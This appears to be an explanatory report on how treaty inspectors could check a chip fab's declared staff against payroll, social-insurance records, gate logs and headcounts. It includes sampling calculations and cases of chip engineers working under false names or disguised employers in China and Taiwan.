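# Checking a chip factory's declared staff against payroll, social-insurance records and headcounts

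## What inspectors would compare, and why staff lists matter

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Its machines lay down and etch the circuits in hundreds of steps, inside nearly dust-free cleanrooms, and most fabs run day and night. Very few fabs can make the chips used to train and run large AI systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced processor chips at around 90 percent. They think only two or three plants support the process used to make most AI chips.

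The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, and no state has signed anything like it. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would track every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, and any fab that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The scheme would work only if it covered every fab, because even one outside it could make chips that nobody counts. Inspectors would therefore need to check whether each declared fab (one that a state has reported to them) does what the state says, and whether the state has another fab that it has not reported.

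A secret fab needs people who have run one before. Much of the knowledge that keeps hundreds of process steps in tune is practical, and it is lost when those people leave. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era*, a 2023 paper on the American chip workforce, describes how decades of offshoring deprived the United States of experienced workers and of the instructors and consultants who might have trained new ones. The size of the workforce is a poor guide to the problem. *JobPulse* (2025), a paper on the engineering workforce, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that California alone had about 82,000 people in the semiconductor industry in April 2025, but it also cites an industry forecast that a third of nearly 4 million new technical jobs in the United States will be unfilled by 2030.

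A government that wanted to staff a hidden fab would find many of the right people in its declared fabs, but it would have to move them and conceal the move. Inspectors could look for signs of this by checking the staff declaration, a list of the people the state says work at a declared fab, with their employer, job and shift. No inspectorate is known to have checked one at a chip fab. The closest experience comes from nursing homes, building sites, state payrolls and armies.

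Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make a serious argument in *How to Catch a GPU* that staff checks are not urgent. They argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too big and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They expect hiding a fab to become easier if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, since a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. In their view, staff checks are a precaution to have ready, and tracking chips and chip-making machines matters more for now.

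### What AI-agreement proposals say about staff

Rather little has been written about checking declared staff, and most of it concerns AI researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) has an entry on "tracking of relevant personnel", which covers the "hundreds to thousands" of experts able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. Scher and Thiergart judge that a state would struggle to build up advanced chip production without these experts. They mention "various measures" for confirming that the experts are not working on covert projects, but name none. A separate entry covers inspection of fabs using human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. They rate such inspection as highly feasible within a year.

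The 2025 draft treaty goes further on employment, with an article that would let an international body monitor the employment status of researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work close to them. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. They add in their commentary that states could extend the monitoring to semiconductor engineers if they accepted the extra cost. The hesitation is over the size of the hardware workforce. Ten large hardware companies employ 896,000 people, including 84,000 at TSMC and 20,000 at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, while the crucial researchers may number a few thousand.

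They suggest monitoring the companies instead, which is cheaper. They reason that the chip industry has so many interlocking suppliers that a small rogue group could hardly build its own fab. That argument is fair for rogue groups but weaker against a government that quietly transfers 300 engineers out of a national chipmaker with help from the company and the suppliers. Checking a declared fab's staff list is a middle course, because inspectors monitor a company's site but also check its staff by name.

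Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the policies in eight proposals. Only two of the proposals, the works by Scher and co-authors just described, include researcher employment monitoring. Three include fab inspections, and only the paper by Scher and Thiergart includes both policies.

Proposals that send inspectors into a fab mostly have them examine physical objects rather than staff. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) would have inspectors estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and examine a sample of chips. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a fuller regime, as a hypothetical and not a recommendation. It includes permanent monitoring of a fab's perimeter and gates, but for chips, machines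 and construction items.

The closest anyone comes to testing a staff list is in a footnote to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, so that a whistleblower can speak without standing out. A company the size of TSMC could not send everyone, so it would send the most relevant people, and a cheating state might lie about who those are. According to the footnote, inspectors could look at a person's publications and social media, test whether the person knows what the job requires, and check whether the claimed number of staff is roughly normal for the role. An impostor might also reveal the deception. These tests work well for catching a clerk who poses as a lithography engineer, but they can't detect that a real lithography engineer spends most of the year at a different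 plant.

The categories that Koopmanschap and Barten found across the eight proposals do not include a check of payroll or social-insurance records. Neither do the 28 mechanisms that Scher (2026) lists for research bans in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The closest measures are "recordkeeping and disclosure on request" and the use of financial intelligence to detect hiring. Baker and colleagues include financial audits among their supplementary measures, but these would check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has two appendices on personnel. A broad category in these catalogues could include comparing a fab's staff name by name with pay or pension records, but none of them lists that comparison as a separate measure.

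### Who is on a fab site

In 2023 TSMC was spending $40 billion on two fabs in Arizona and needed about 4,500 new hires to run them, according to *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era*. That figure covers the process engineers, technicians, managers and office staff hired to operate the plants, but not everyone who enters the site.

Temporary-work agencies supply some of a fab's operators. Machine vendors send engineers to install and service their equipment, and some of these engineers stay for months or years and know the production line as well as anyone on the fab's own staff. Gas and chemical suppliers, cleaning firms, caterers and security companies also have crews on site. Builders come and go while the fab is expanding, and during a large expansion they can outnumber the people making chips. All these workers have different employers, some of them foreign,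 so an agreement would have to say which of them belong in the staff declaration. If it asks only for the fab's own employees, a state can employ its most valuable people through an agency and leave them off the declaration without breaking the rules.

Shifts complicate any count. Suppose, for illustration, that three quarters of those 4,500 people work in four rotating crews on twelve-hour shifts, and the rest work weekday office hours. Each crew then has about 840 people. Inspectors would find around 1,970 people on a weekday morning, when one crew and the office staff are present, but only about 840 at night, less than a fifth of the list. An honest fab would produce both counts even with nobody on holiday or ill.

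### Five records of the same people

Inspectors would have five sources to set against each other, and the sources differ chiefly in who makes them.

The state makes the staff declaration, normally from lists the company has drawn up. The declaration commits the state to particular names on a particular date, so any later discrepancy needs an explanation, but on its own it proves nothing about who works where.

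A payroll entry proves that someone arranged to pay a person of that name. A matching bank transfer is better evidence than the employer's own payroll file, because a second organisation carried it out. Neither proves that the person did any work, or at which site. The fab's payroll will also omit agency operators and the machine suppliers' engineers, who are paid by other companies, so inspectors need several payrolls to cover one building.

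The social-insurance register is the state's record of who pays pension, health and unemployment contributions, and through which employer. Employers file the reports and a public agency keeps them. The register is more useful than payroll because contributions cost money every month and workers have a reason to complain about errors, since their pensions depend on the entries. It can also reveal a second employer that the fab never mentioned. But it often doesn't show where people work. A company with three plants may report everyone through its head office, and engineers on a posting from abroad may stay insured in their home country.

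The gate log is the electronic record of badges or biometrics read at the entrance, and the site's operator usually keeps it. It is the only routine record of the four that gives evidence of who was on site. A badge reading shows only that the badge went through the gate, and a colleague could have carried it. A fingerprint or face reading ties the entry to a particular person, provided the operator enrolled that person under the right name and did not alter the file afterwards. Inspectors could also keep their own gate log. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Scher and colleagues use as a precedent for monitoring fabs, allowed continuous monitoring at the gates of designated missile plants, including weighing vehicles as they left. A similar post at a fab could record people as well as vehicles.

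The headcount is the only source that inspectors produce themselves, by counting everyone physically present at a given time. It is hard to fake in front of them, but it gives the least detail. A total of 1,970 does not show whether those are the same 1,970 people named in the declaration. To link the total to the list, inspectors use a named-sample check, drawing names at random from the declaration and asking to see each person, or proof of where that person is. Sampling arithmetic determines how many names they need and how far they can trust the result.

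Matching the sources name by name and explaining every difference is called reconciliation. Most of the work lies in the explaining.

### Four ways the records can disagree

| Mismatch | Honest causes | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Listed but unpaid | An agency or supplier pays the wage; unpaid leave; a new starter before the first payday | A ghost employee, a name with no working person behind it |
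| Paid but never present | Long illness, parental leave, training abroad, an office job in another building | A diverted worker, who is real but works elsewhere; or a ghost employee with a wage |
| Present but unlisted | A visitor, an emergency repair crew, builders whom the agreement leaves out | An unlisted worker, perhaps on production that the state has not declared |
| Present under another identity | A misspelling, a married name, two ways of writing a Chinese or Korean name in Latin letters | A stand-in for an absent engineer, or a specialist with a false-name badge |

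The mismatches in every row can have innocent causes, such as error or ordinary absence, and a large workforce will produce these false alarms every week. Too many of them waste inspectors' time and make real problems easier to miss, because inspectors who have repeatedly heard "parental leave" as an explanation will tend to accept it.

The rows are also connected. Suppose a state moves 300 engineers to a hidden site. If it removes them from the declaration, inspectors can ask where they went and who now does their work. It can avoid those questions by leaving them on the list, and then they are paid but never present. If it replaces them with invented names, it must supply wages, contributions and badge records for 300 people who do not exist, and find people to pose as them in a named-sample check. Leaving the real names in place is much easier, so "paid but never present" is the row to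 watch at a fab, although it is also the row with the most innocent explanations.

### Why this is harder than catching payroll fraud

Auditors have long looked for ghost employees, but their methods only partly apply here. In ordinary payroll fraud, someone invents a worker, or keeps a dead one on the payroll, and takes the wages. The employer loses money, so it has good reason to help the auditor.

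A declared fab's staff list can be false without any payroll theft. An entry may name a real engineer, with a genuine degree, salary and pension contributions, who works 500 kilometres away. Comparing payroll with the social-insurance register will not reveal this, since both are correct. Only evidence of where the engineer works can do so. Unlike a ghost worker, a diverted worker can also come back for an inspection. The 2025 draft treaty gives a state up to 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, during which officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave. That suits a search for smuggled chips, but in a staff check the concern is people arriving, and 24 hours is ample time for an absent engineer to fly back.

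The other difficulty is that the state under inspection may control the records. Comparing records can expose a false payroll because an employer does not usually control the pension agency, so the two sets of records disagree. A government that has decided to cheat may control the pension agency and the tax office, and may also own the chipmaker. It could make all the written records agree, in which case they would not independently confirm one another.

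Inspectors can still learn from records under official control, though not the same things as from independent ones. To falsify several registers consistently, someone would have to invent entries going back years and make them match related records, such as sick notes and previous employers' files. This would also take clerks, who would then know about the forgery. Baker and colleagues note that forging documents for a financial audit is similarly harder when some of the people who know about it might talk.

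For AI training code, the same team suggests that inspectors take away a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anybody alters the file. Inspectors could take a hash of the social-insurance register on the day of the declaration. The hash would not reveal anyone's pension details or give foreign recruiters a list of the state's best engineers. If the state later opened part of the register to settle a dispute, inspectors could check that it matched the version from that day, provided the state had hashed the records in small enough pieces. This would catch only later changes, not entries that were already false when the hash was taken.

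Inspectors could also use records outside the host government's control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced fabs use. Its payroll and travel records could confirm or contradict part of a fab's staff declaration by showing where it sent its service engineers. How much of the staff list these records cover depends on how many foreigners the fab still needs, and Scher and colleagues note that China is building its own chip supply chain.

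## A worked example: checking a declared fab of 2,000 people

This example uses an invented fab that declares 2,000 staff. Of these, 800 work office hours on weekdays and 1,200 work in four shift crews of 300, with one crew on site at any time. The declaration includes everyone who regularly works there, whoever pays them. On an ordinary day, 8 percent of the people due at work are on holiday, ill or on a course.

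The state has moved either 40 of the 2,000 staff (the smaller scheme) or 200 (the larger scheme) to a hidden fab 500 kilometres away. It still lists them on the declaration and pays them through the declared fab. All these numbers are assumptions, as are any below without a source.

### Step 1: matching the records

Inspectors first compare the declaration with payroll and the social-insurance register, using each person's name, date of birth and insurance number. Suppose 4 percent of honest records fail to match because of errors. If 40 of the 2,000 workers have been diverted, the other 1,960 produce about 78 false alarms. If the comparison also flags all 40 diverted workers, inspectors have about 118 names to explain, and about one flag in three is real. If 200 workers have been diverted and all are flagged, there are 72 false alarms, and nearly three flags in four are real. An honest fab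 of the same size would produce 80 flags, all false.

That last case occurred in Texas when officials ran the state's voter roll through SAVE, a federal system for checking citizenship. The Texas Tribune found at least 87 voters in 29 counties whom the system had wrongly flagged as noncitizens. In Duval County, all three people it flagged were citizens. Manual review also makes errors. The Washington Times (2026) reported that staff who reviewed SAVE records manually were right 98 percent of the time in 2025, down from 99 percent the year before. At that rate, inspectors would misjudge about two of the 118 names.

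The 4 percent comes from the United States, where the Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps a master file of every social security number it has issued, about 435 million by late 2005. Auditors from the SSA's Office of the Inspector General drew 2,430 records at random, in equal groups of native-born citizens, foreign-born citizens and noncitizens (*Accuracy of the Social Security Administration's Numident File*, 2006). They compared the records with the original applications and, where they could, with immigration files. In 136 cases they found a discrepancy that led to a wrong answer in an employment check. After allowing for each group's share of the file, they estimated that 4.1 percent of all records had such discrepancies.

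That is probably too high for a fab. Of the 136 discrepancies, 76 concerned citizenship, which a staff check can ignore. Another 33 concerned people who may have died, whose records the employment check had wrongly passed. The remaining 27 were errors in a name or date of birth. Weighting those 27 by the size of each group gives a rate of about 0.7 percent, or 13 false alarms at the example fab.

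The same audit includes a much worse result, in which the immigration agency could not find 304 of the 810 noncitizens in its files. The agency had to search by name and birth date because it indexes people by a different number, and it warned that some of the 304 might never have entered the country legally. If inspectors had to match a fab's 200 foreign engineers across two registers with no shared number, the same failure rate would leave 75 unmatched.

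American employers make a similar comparison for new recruits through E-Verify, a federal system that checks each recruit's details against the SSA's master file and immigration records. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs E-Verify, hired the research firm Westat to measure its accuracy. According to USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*, the share of workers the system first flagged and later cleared fell from 0.7 percent in 2005 to 0.3 percent in 2010. Name mismatches in SSA records accounted for a third of the final rejections of people who had the right to work. Some government forms had too little space for long or compound names.

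No outside researcher has measured the error rate since then, according to Hahn's *E-Verify* (2025), testimony to Congress for an advocacy group that opposes expanding the system. Hahn adds that Los Angeles County found much higher rates in its own E-Verify checks, 2.7 percent in 2008 and 2.0 percent in 2009. In the government's figures for fiscal 2024, reported in AP's *What is E-Verify, which is used to vet employment eligibility*, the system confirmed 98.3 percent of 43.5 million checks automatically and found about 1.5 percent not authorised to work. The remaining 0.2 percent or so had to clear up a mismatch before the system confirmed them.

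| Honest records that fail to match | Origin of the rate | False alarms among 1,960 honest staff | Share of flags that are real, if matching flags all 40 diverted workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | SSA master file, all discrepancies, 2006 | 78 | 34% |
| 2% | Los Angeles County, 2009 | 39 | 51% |
| 0.7% | SSA master file, names and birth dates only, 2006 | 13 | 75% |
| 0.3% | E-Verify nationally, 2010 | 6 | 87% |

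A first inspection would probably start near the top of the table. E-Verify reached the bottom row after years of repairs, including a prompt for employers to recheck their typing before the system flagged anyone. False alarms also take time to resolve. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the SSA estimated in the 1990s that it spent less than 50 cents recording a wage report that matched its files and an average of $300 correcting one that did not. If an inspector needs half a day to explain each of 118 flags, the job takes 59 working days.

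The last column of the table is a generous best case, because a diverted worker's records are genuine and matching is not especially likely to flag them. If diverted workers' records fail to match at the same 4 percent rate as everyone else's, one or two of the 40 will be among the 80 flags. That is on average 2 percent of the flags, the same as their share of the whole list, so inspectors would do just as well choosing names at random.

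Borrowed identities get past a match for a similar reason. In its 2009 evaluation of E-Verify, Westat estimated that 54 percent of unauthorised workers passed the initial check in the spring of 2008, with a plausible range of 37 to 64 percent. Most of them passed by presenting the details of a real person who had the right to work. About four in five of the flags the system did raise were correct, and it wrongly flagged only 0.8 percent of authorised workers.

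Those estimates are now out of date, and USCIS has since added passport photos and some driving-licence data. But the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification* (late 2025) explains that E-Verify can confirm that a document is genuine but still cannot connect it to the person presenting it. The employer has to compare the faces in the photo check. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021), the system also cleared about 280,000 noncitizens in fiscal 2019 without any photo matching. At a declared fab, the employer is the party under inspection, so inspectors would have to compare the faces themselves.

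Investigators can sometimes catch a borrowed identity by checking whether it also appears in other employers' records. In January 2026 federal agents searched 14 restaurants of the Zipps chain around Phoenix, where a manager had allegedly used other people's identities to get kitchen staff through E-Verify. Wage records for a single quarter showed 76 employees who each had three to 42 other active employers, according to the IRS's *Execution of federal search warrants at 14 Phoenix-area Zipps restaurants* (2026). KJZZ's *Zipps Sports Grill kitchen manager gets prison over undocumented workers* (2026) reports that the manager later received five months in prison. A similar search across the whole social-insurance register would expose a ghost employee whose name belonged to someone with a job elsewhere, but not an engineer whose only registered employer is the declared fab.

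### Step 2: counting heads

Inspectors arrive unannounced on a Tuesday morning. According to the declaration, 1,100 people are due on site, the 800 day staff and one crew of 300. With 8 percent away for ordinary reasons, inspectors should count about 1,012. Now suppose the state has diverted 200 people to the hidden fab, spread evenly across the list. That removes 110 of the 1,100 people due. With 8 percent of the remaining 990 away for ordinary reasons, inspectors count about 911.

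If 8 percent is the normal absence rate, a shortfall of 101 is much too large to be chance. When people are absent independently of one another, the count at an honest fab has a standard deviation of about 9, so inspectors would very rarely see fewer than 985. But inspectors don't know the normal rate. An honest fab with 17 percent absence would also produce a count of 911, and a flu outbreak or a school holiday might explain that much absence. The smaller scheme is even harder to detect, because diverting 40 workers gives a count of about 992, which an honest fab with just under 10 percent absence would also produce.

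A second count at night can help if the state has diverted staff unevenly across shifts. Suppose that all 200 came from the day staff, where many of the process engineers are likely to work. The Tuesday morning count then drops to 828, a quarter below the number due, while the night count is a normal 276 out of 300. Flu would be unlikely to reduce only the day count.

Managers can also easily raise a headcount by calling in off-duty staff, and the total alone will not reveal the extra people. On a weekday morning, 900 of the 2,000 declared staff can legitimately be at home, and with a day's warning managers could ask 101 of them to come in. Staffing in American nursing homes also rises around inspections.

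Still, a low count gives inspectors something to follow up. A count of 911 means 189 people are absent, when 88 would be normal. Each absence should have left a leave form, a sick note or a travel booking dated before the inspectors arrived, but inspectors need the absent employees' names to ask for these records.

### Step 3: asking for people by name

In a named-sample check, inspectors draw n names at random from the N on the declaration, of whom D are diverted workers. Write C(N, n) for the number of different samples of n names that a list of N allows. Every sample is equally likely. A sample with no diverted worker in it must come entirely from the N − D honest names, and there are C(N − D, n) such samples. The chance of drawing at least one diverted worker is therefore:

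P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

A sample of 3 names can be drawn from a list of 10 in 120 ways. If 2 of the 10 are diverted workers, 56 of those samples include neither of them, so the chance of drawing at least one is 64 in 120, or 53 percent.

Inspectors usually need the sum the other way round, because they want to know how many names to draw. Any one diverted worker escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If we treat the D escapes as independent, which is nearly right when the sample is a small part of the list, all of them escape with probability (1 − n/N)^D. Set this equal to b, the chance of missing them all that inspectors are willing to accept, and solve for n:

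n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

For 95 percent confidence b is 0.05, and for 99 percent it is 0.01. With N at 2,000 the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Diverted workers | Names for 95% confidence | Names for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 46 |
| 40 | 145 | 218 |
| 10 | 518 | 739 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 1,980 |

Thirty names is a morning's work. To find one diverted worker, on the other hand, inspectors would have to see almost everybody.

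The number of names inspectors need to check depends mainly on the share of staff who have been diverted, and much less on the length of the list. If that share is 2 percent, about 150 names are enough for 95 percent confidence, whether the list has 2,000 names or 84,000, as at TSMC. But a hidden fab needs a certain number of engineers, and that number is a smaller share of a larger company's staff. If a state took 300 people from a company of 84,000, inspectors would need about 835 names. A state could therefore hide the diversion better by taking a few people from every site of a large company than by taking them all from one fab.

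### How notice changes the odds

The formulas give the chance of drawing a diverted worker, but inspectors still have to show that the person was diverted. On average, a sample of 30 contains three diverted workers when there are 200 on the list, and a sample of 145 contains 2.9 when there are 40. With 24 hours to produce everyone in the sample, the state can easily bring back about three people in either case.

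If inspectors have a chance q of exposing each diverted worker they draw, their chance of exposing at least one is roughly 1 − (1 − qn/N)^D. For 30 names and 200 diverted workers, this is 95 percent when exposure is certain, 78 percent when q is one half, 45 percent when q is one fifth and 26 percent when q is one tenth. The results for 145 names and 40 diverted workers are almost the same. To restore the 95 percent chance, inspectors must roughly divide the sample size by q, so when q is one fifth they need 149 names instead of 30, or 722 instead of 145.

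The value of q depends largely on how long the fab has to present the workers inspectors ask to see. If the journey from the hidden fab takes five hours, a one-hour deadline exposes nearly every diverted worker the fab has listed as at work that day, while a six-hour deadline exposes hardly any. If the hidden fab is 20 kilometres away instead of 500, even one hour may be too long, so inspectors would want to see people at their workstations within minutes.

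The state may also get notice of the visit, which matters less than notice of the names. Suppose it learns a day ahead that inspectors are coming, but they draw the names on arrival and want to see everyone within the hour. The state can't tell which three people it will need, so it has to bring all 200 engineers back from the hidden fab. That would stop much of the work there for a day or more, and other governments might notice the traffic. But the 40 engineers in the smaller scheme would fit on one coach, so inspectors need a surprise visit as well as a surprise list to detect that scheme.

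The state could also give an excuse for each missing person, most easily that they are off shift. In a sample of 30 from the whole list, 13 or 14 people would normally be off duty on a weekday morning. Inspectors can rule out this excuse by sampling only from the 1,100 people due on site. In the larger scheme, 110 of those are diverted workers, so about 30 names are still enough. If the state responds by listing all 200 diverted workers as members of the shift crews, each crew of 300 contains 50 of them, and inspectors visiting at night need to check fewer than 20 names.

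Leave is harder to deal with. In a sample of 30 people due at work, an honest fab would have two or three away. Under the larger fraud, if the state claims that every diverted worker is on leave, about five would be away. But an honest fab would also have five or more away in roughly one visit out of eleven, so five absences explained as leave are only weak evidence of fraud.

Inspectors can insist on leave records from before the draw, and they can keep the names of everyone excused and ask for the same people next time. A worker who is away on 8 percent of days has about one chance in 2,000 of being away on three separate visits, so on a list of 2,000 about one person would miss all three by chance. People on parental leave or with long illnesses would also be absent, but they are few enough for inspectors to visit at home.

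Repeat visits also raise the chance of detection. If a single visit has a 45 percent chance of exposing somebody, four independent visits have a 91 percent chance. The visits are independent only if the state's luck on one doesn't carry over to the next. A state with a reliable way to get its engineers back in time will pass all four. A state that sends stand-ins can also pass all four, unless inspectors recorded fingerprints or faces when the state made its declaration.

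### Step 4: people on no list

However many names inspectors draw from the declaration, they will never draw an unlisted worker. Suppose now that the example fab's list is incomplete. Inspectors can estimate how many people it leaves out by making a second list and seeing how far the two overlap, a method that biologists use to count fish. If n1 people are on the first list, n2 on the second and m on both, the estimated total is:

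N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the 2,000 declared staff. Over two weeks, inspectors identify 600 different people at random inside the fab and find 500 of them on the declaration. The estimate is 2,000 × 600 / 500, or 2,400 people. Inspectors have met 100 unlisted workers and can infer that there are about 300 more.

Five sixths of the people on the second list are also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of everyone, the first list must also cover about five sixths of everyone, so its 2,000 people imply a total of about 2,400. The estimate depends on the sample being fair. If the unlisted people work only at night and inspectors walk round only by day, the estimate will be too low. Diverted workers also distort the estimate, because they are on the declaration but inspectors can never meet them in the building.

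The method fails when the same party writes both lists. Suppose the state copies 1,900 names from the declaration into a payroll file and supplies that file as the second list. The overlap is 1,900, so the estimate is 2,000 × 1,900 / 1,900 = 2,000. The estimate would be the same whether the fab had no unlisted workers or 1,000.

Lists that barely overlap by design cause the opposite error. If the first list contains only the fab's 2,000 direct employees and the second contains only an agency's 300 temporary workers, perhaps 10 people who recently changed jobs will be on both. The formula then gives a workforce of 60,000.

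Even a sound estimate covers only people who could have appeared on the second list, so it misses the staff of a hidden fab, who never pass through the declared fab's gate. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts that the older system for verifying non-proliferation concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though in every known case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Inspectors now use tips from national intelligence agencies to help them look for secret sites.

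For chip engineers, the second list would have to come from outside the country. Suppose a state's declared fabs together list 5,000 process engineers. Foreign machine makers have trained 400 process engineers who, as far as anyone knows, still work at fabs in that country, and 340 of them are on the declarations. The estimate is 5,000 × 400 / 340, or about 5,900 engineers, about 900 more than the state declared. Inspectors should not rely on that figure, since some of the 60 missing trainees may have retired, emigrated or moved to a chip-design firm. But they have the 60 names and can ask the state where each person works.

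## Chip engineers who worked under another employer or another name

According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML employees built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, some of them working under false names. Taiwan and South Korea have pursued other cases, in which engineers allegedly worked for a Chinese chip company while a different company appeared as their employer. These engineers are the closest known examples of the people fab inspectors would be looking for, although nobody in these cases was checking a staff declaration.

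### False names in a Shenzhen laboratory

Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the team finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated extreme-ultraviolet light, but by December 2025 it had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The laboratory was building a machine and was not a fab, but the project matters here because a state that cannot buy from ASML would need such a machine to make the most advanced chips at a hidden site.

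One recruit, a veteran Chinese engineer from ASML, received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identification card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was instructed to call them by those names at work. This account comes from one person familiar with his recruitment. A second person independently confirmed that recruits received false cards and said the aim was to hide their identities from other workers in the building. Reuters named neither person because the project is confidential.

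Chinese authorities and Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the wider effort, did not respond to Reuters. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, dismissed the story as a product of Western unease but did not deny that a high-security laboratory existed, Asia Times noted. ASML said it "vigilantly guards" its trade secrets and cannot restrict where former employees work.

Reuters did not report how many people had false names or who employed them on paper. It is also unclear what kind of card they received, which matters a lot to an inspector. If the card was only a site badge, and the engineer's pay and pension contributions continued under his real name, an inspector comparing the records would have found him quickly, because the name in the gate log would have no payroll or insurance entry and his real name would be on the payroll but not in the gate log.

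If the state had issued a man a false identity with its own entry in the social-insurance register, the records would all match. A named-sample check would probably miss him too, because he would answer to the name on the list and his colleagues would know him by it. If inspectors had recorded his face when the state made its declaration, they would only have tied it to the alias. They might notice that a man in his fifties had paid no contributions before 2020, but someone who had really spent 20 years in the Netherlands would have the same gap, so the test would raise false alarms about the people inspectors most wanted to identify.

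The engineer knew his former colleagues by sight, which suggests a better test. Inspectors could bring ASML veterans with them or compare faces with old staff photographs. Reuters reported that European privacy laws already limit ASML's ability to track former employees, so an agreement would need to let ASML share those photographs for inspections.

Many of the recruits may have had no listed employer where a headcount could reveal their absence. The team included recently retired engineers and scientists, whom recruiters favoured because they knew the technology and faced fewer professional constraints. A retired engineer's name would appear only on an outside list, such as ASML's record of people who had left.

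It is easier to find out where recruits work if they keep publishing. Reuters named Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, as one of the experts who returned to China during the national recruitment drive. His team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents in 18 months. Asia Times traced his moves to the institute in 2021 and to Beihang University in October 2025, and found no public evidence that he had moved to Shenzhen or had any formal tie to Huawei's project. Inspectors could establish this much remotely, although a patent filing does not show where its inventor works day to day.

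Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with Huawei's operations, that the company had sent employees to offices, fabs and research centres across China for the chip effort. Those on semiconductor teams often slept on site and could not go home during the working week. Huawei kept the teams apart, and few people inside the company knew the scope of the work.

Companies often post staff to other sites, and Reuters did not report that Huawei's records gave a false workplace for anyone. But suppose a posted engineer had stayed on a declared site's list. As with any diverted worker, matching payroll against insurance records would not reveal this. Named-sample checks would find him absent every time, because he was away for the whole of every working week. His old teammates might be able to tell an interviewer only that he had left for work they knew nothing about.

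### Taiwan: real names, disguised owners

In the Taiwanese cases, companies allegedly disguised who owned them, and the engineers generally did not need false names. Taiwanese law bars Chinese investment in parts of the chip industry, including chip design, and requires official review in others. The justice ministry's Investigation Bureau suspects many Chinese companies of evading these rules by hiring through firms that passed as Taiwanese or foreign. The bureau set up a task force in late 2020 and has announced at least three large rounds of searches since March 2025.

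| Announced | Companies under investigation | Places searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The 2025 announcement named SMIC. The bureau alleged that SMIC had set up a branch in Taiwan that posed as a Samoan company and tried to hire local engineers, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Taiwan probes Chinese chipmaker SMIC for allegedly poaching staff* (2025). A SMIC representative did not respond to requests for comment. heise online's *Taiwan*, a German account of the same searches, describes another of the 11 companies, Shenzhen Torey Microelectronics, which allegedly opened offices in Tainan and Hsinchu under false names. The managers there are said to have regularly shared chip research with the Chinese parent company.

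The companies under investigation in March 2026 included the chip designer SG Micro and Anker Innovations, which makes mobile power devices. They did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its reporter Wen-Yee Lee. In an August statement, the bureau alleged that 17 companies had concealed their Chinese backers, according to AFP's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026). AFP did not name the companies or include any response from them.

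Most of the investigations have not so far ended in a conviction, and a search does not establish guilt. Rest of World's *Taiwan's six-year hunt for China's undercover chip labs* drew on unpublished government data, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* gives the totals from it as 166 investigations and at least 36 convictions since 2020. TechRadar's *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* reports that 33 of those convictions involved semiconductor research, development or design.

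The public accounts contain very little about what first led the bureau to these companies. An exception is a case in the Taipei Times (2022), in which a firm presented itself as a Taiwanese data-analysis company, but officials believed it was an arm of a Shanghai chip company and was sending design blueprints to China. The bureau watched the firm for nearly a year before summoning its owner, who was later released on bail. Payments were a weak lead in such cases because some Chinese firms had set up their units in tax havens, which made money from China harder to identify.

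Reconciliation probably would not have exposed the data-analysis company. Its engineers could have been on its payroll, insured through it and working at its desks, in which case the records and headcounts would all have agreed. The false statements were about the company's owner and its line of business. A visitor counting staff would have seen nothing wrong unless they also recognized the chip design work on the engineers' screens.

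Asking the staff may not help either, because they may not know who funds their employer. Gear Live (2026) describes an engineer at Blue Ocean Smart System who took a well-paid job with what he was told was an American firm. Vincent Huang, a Taipei lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned by the bureau, said that some of his clients struggled to prove they could not have checked who was funding their employer. Hui He, who leads research on China's semiconductor industry at the consultancy Omdia, rejects the official framing of these cases altogether.

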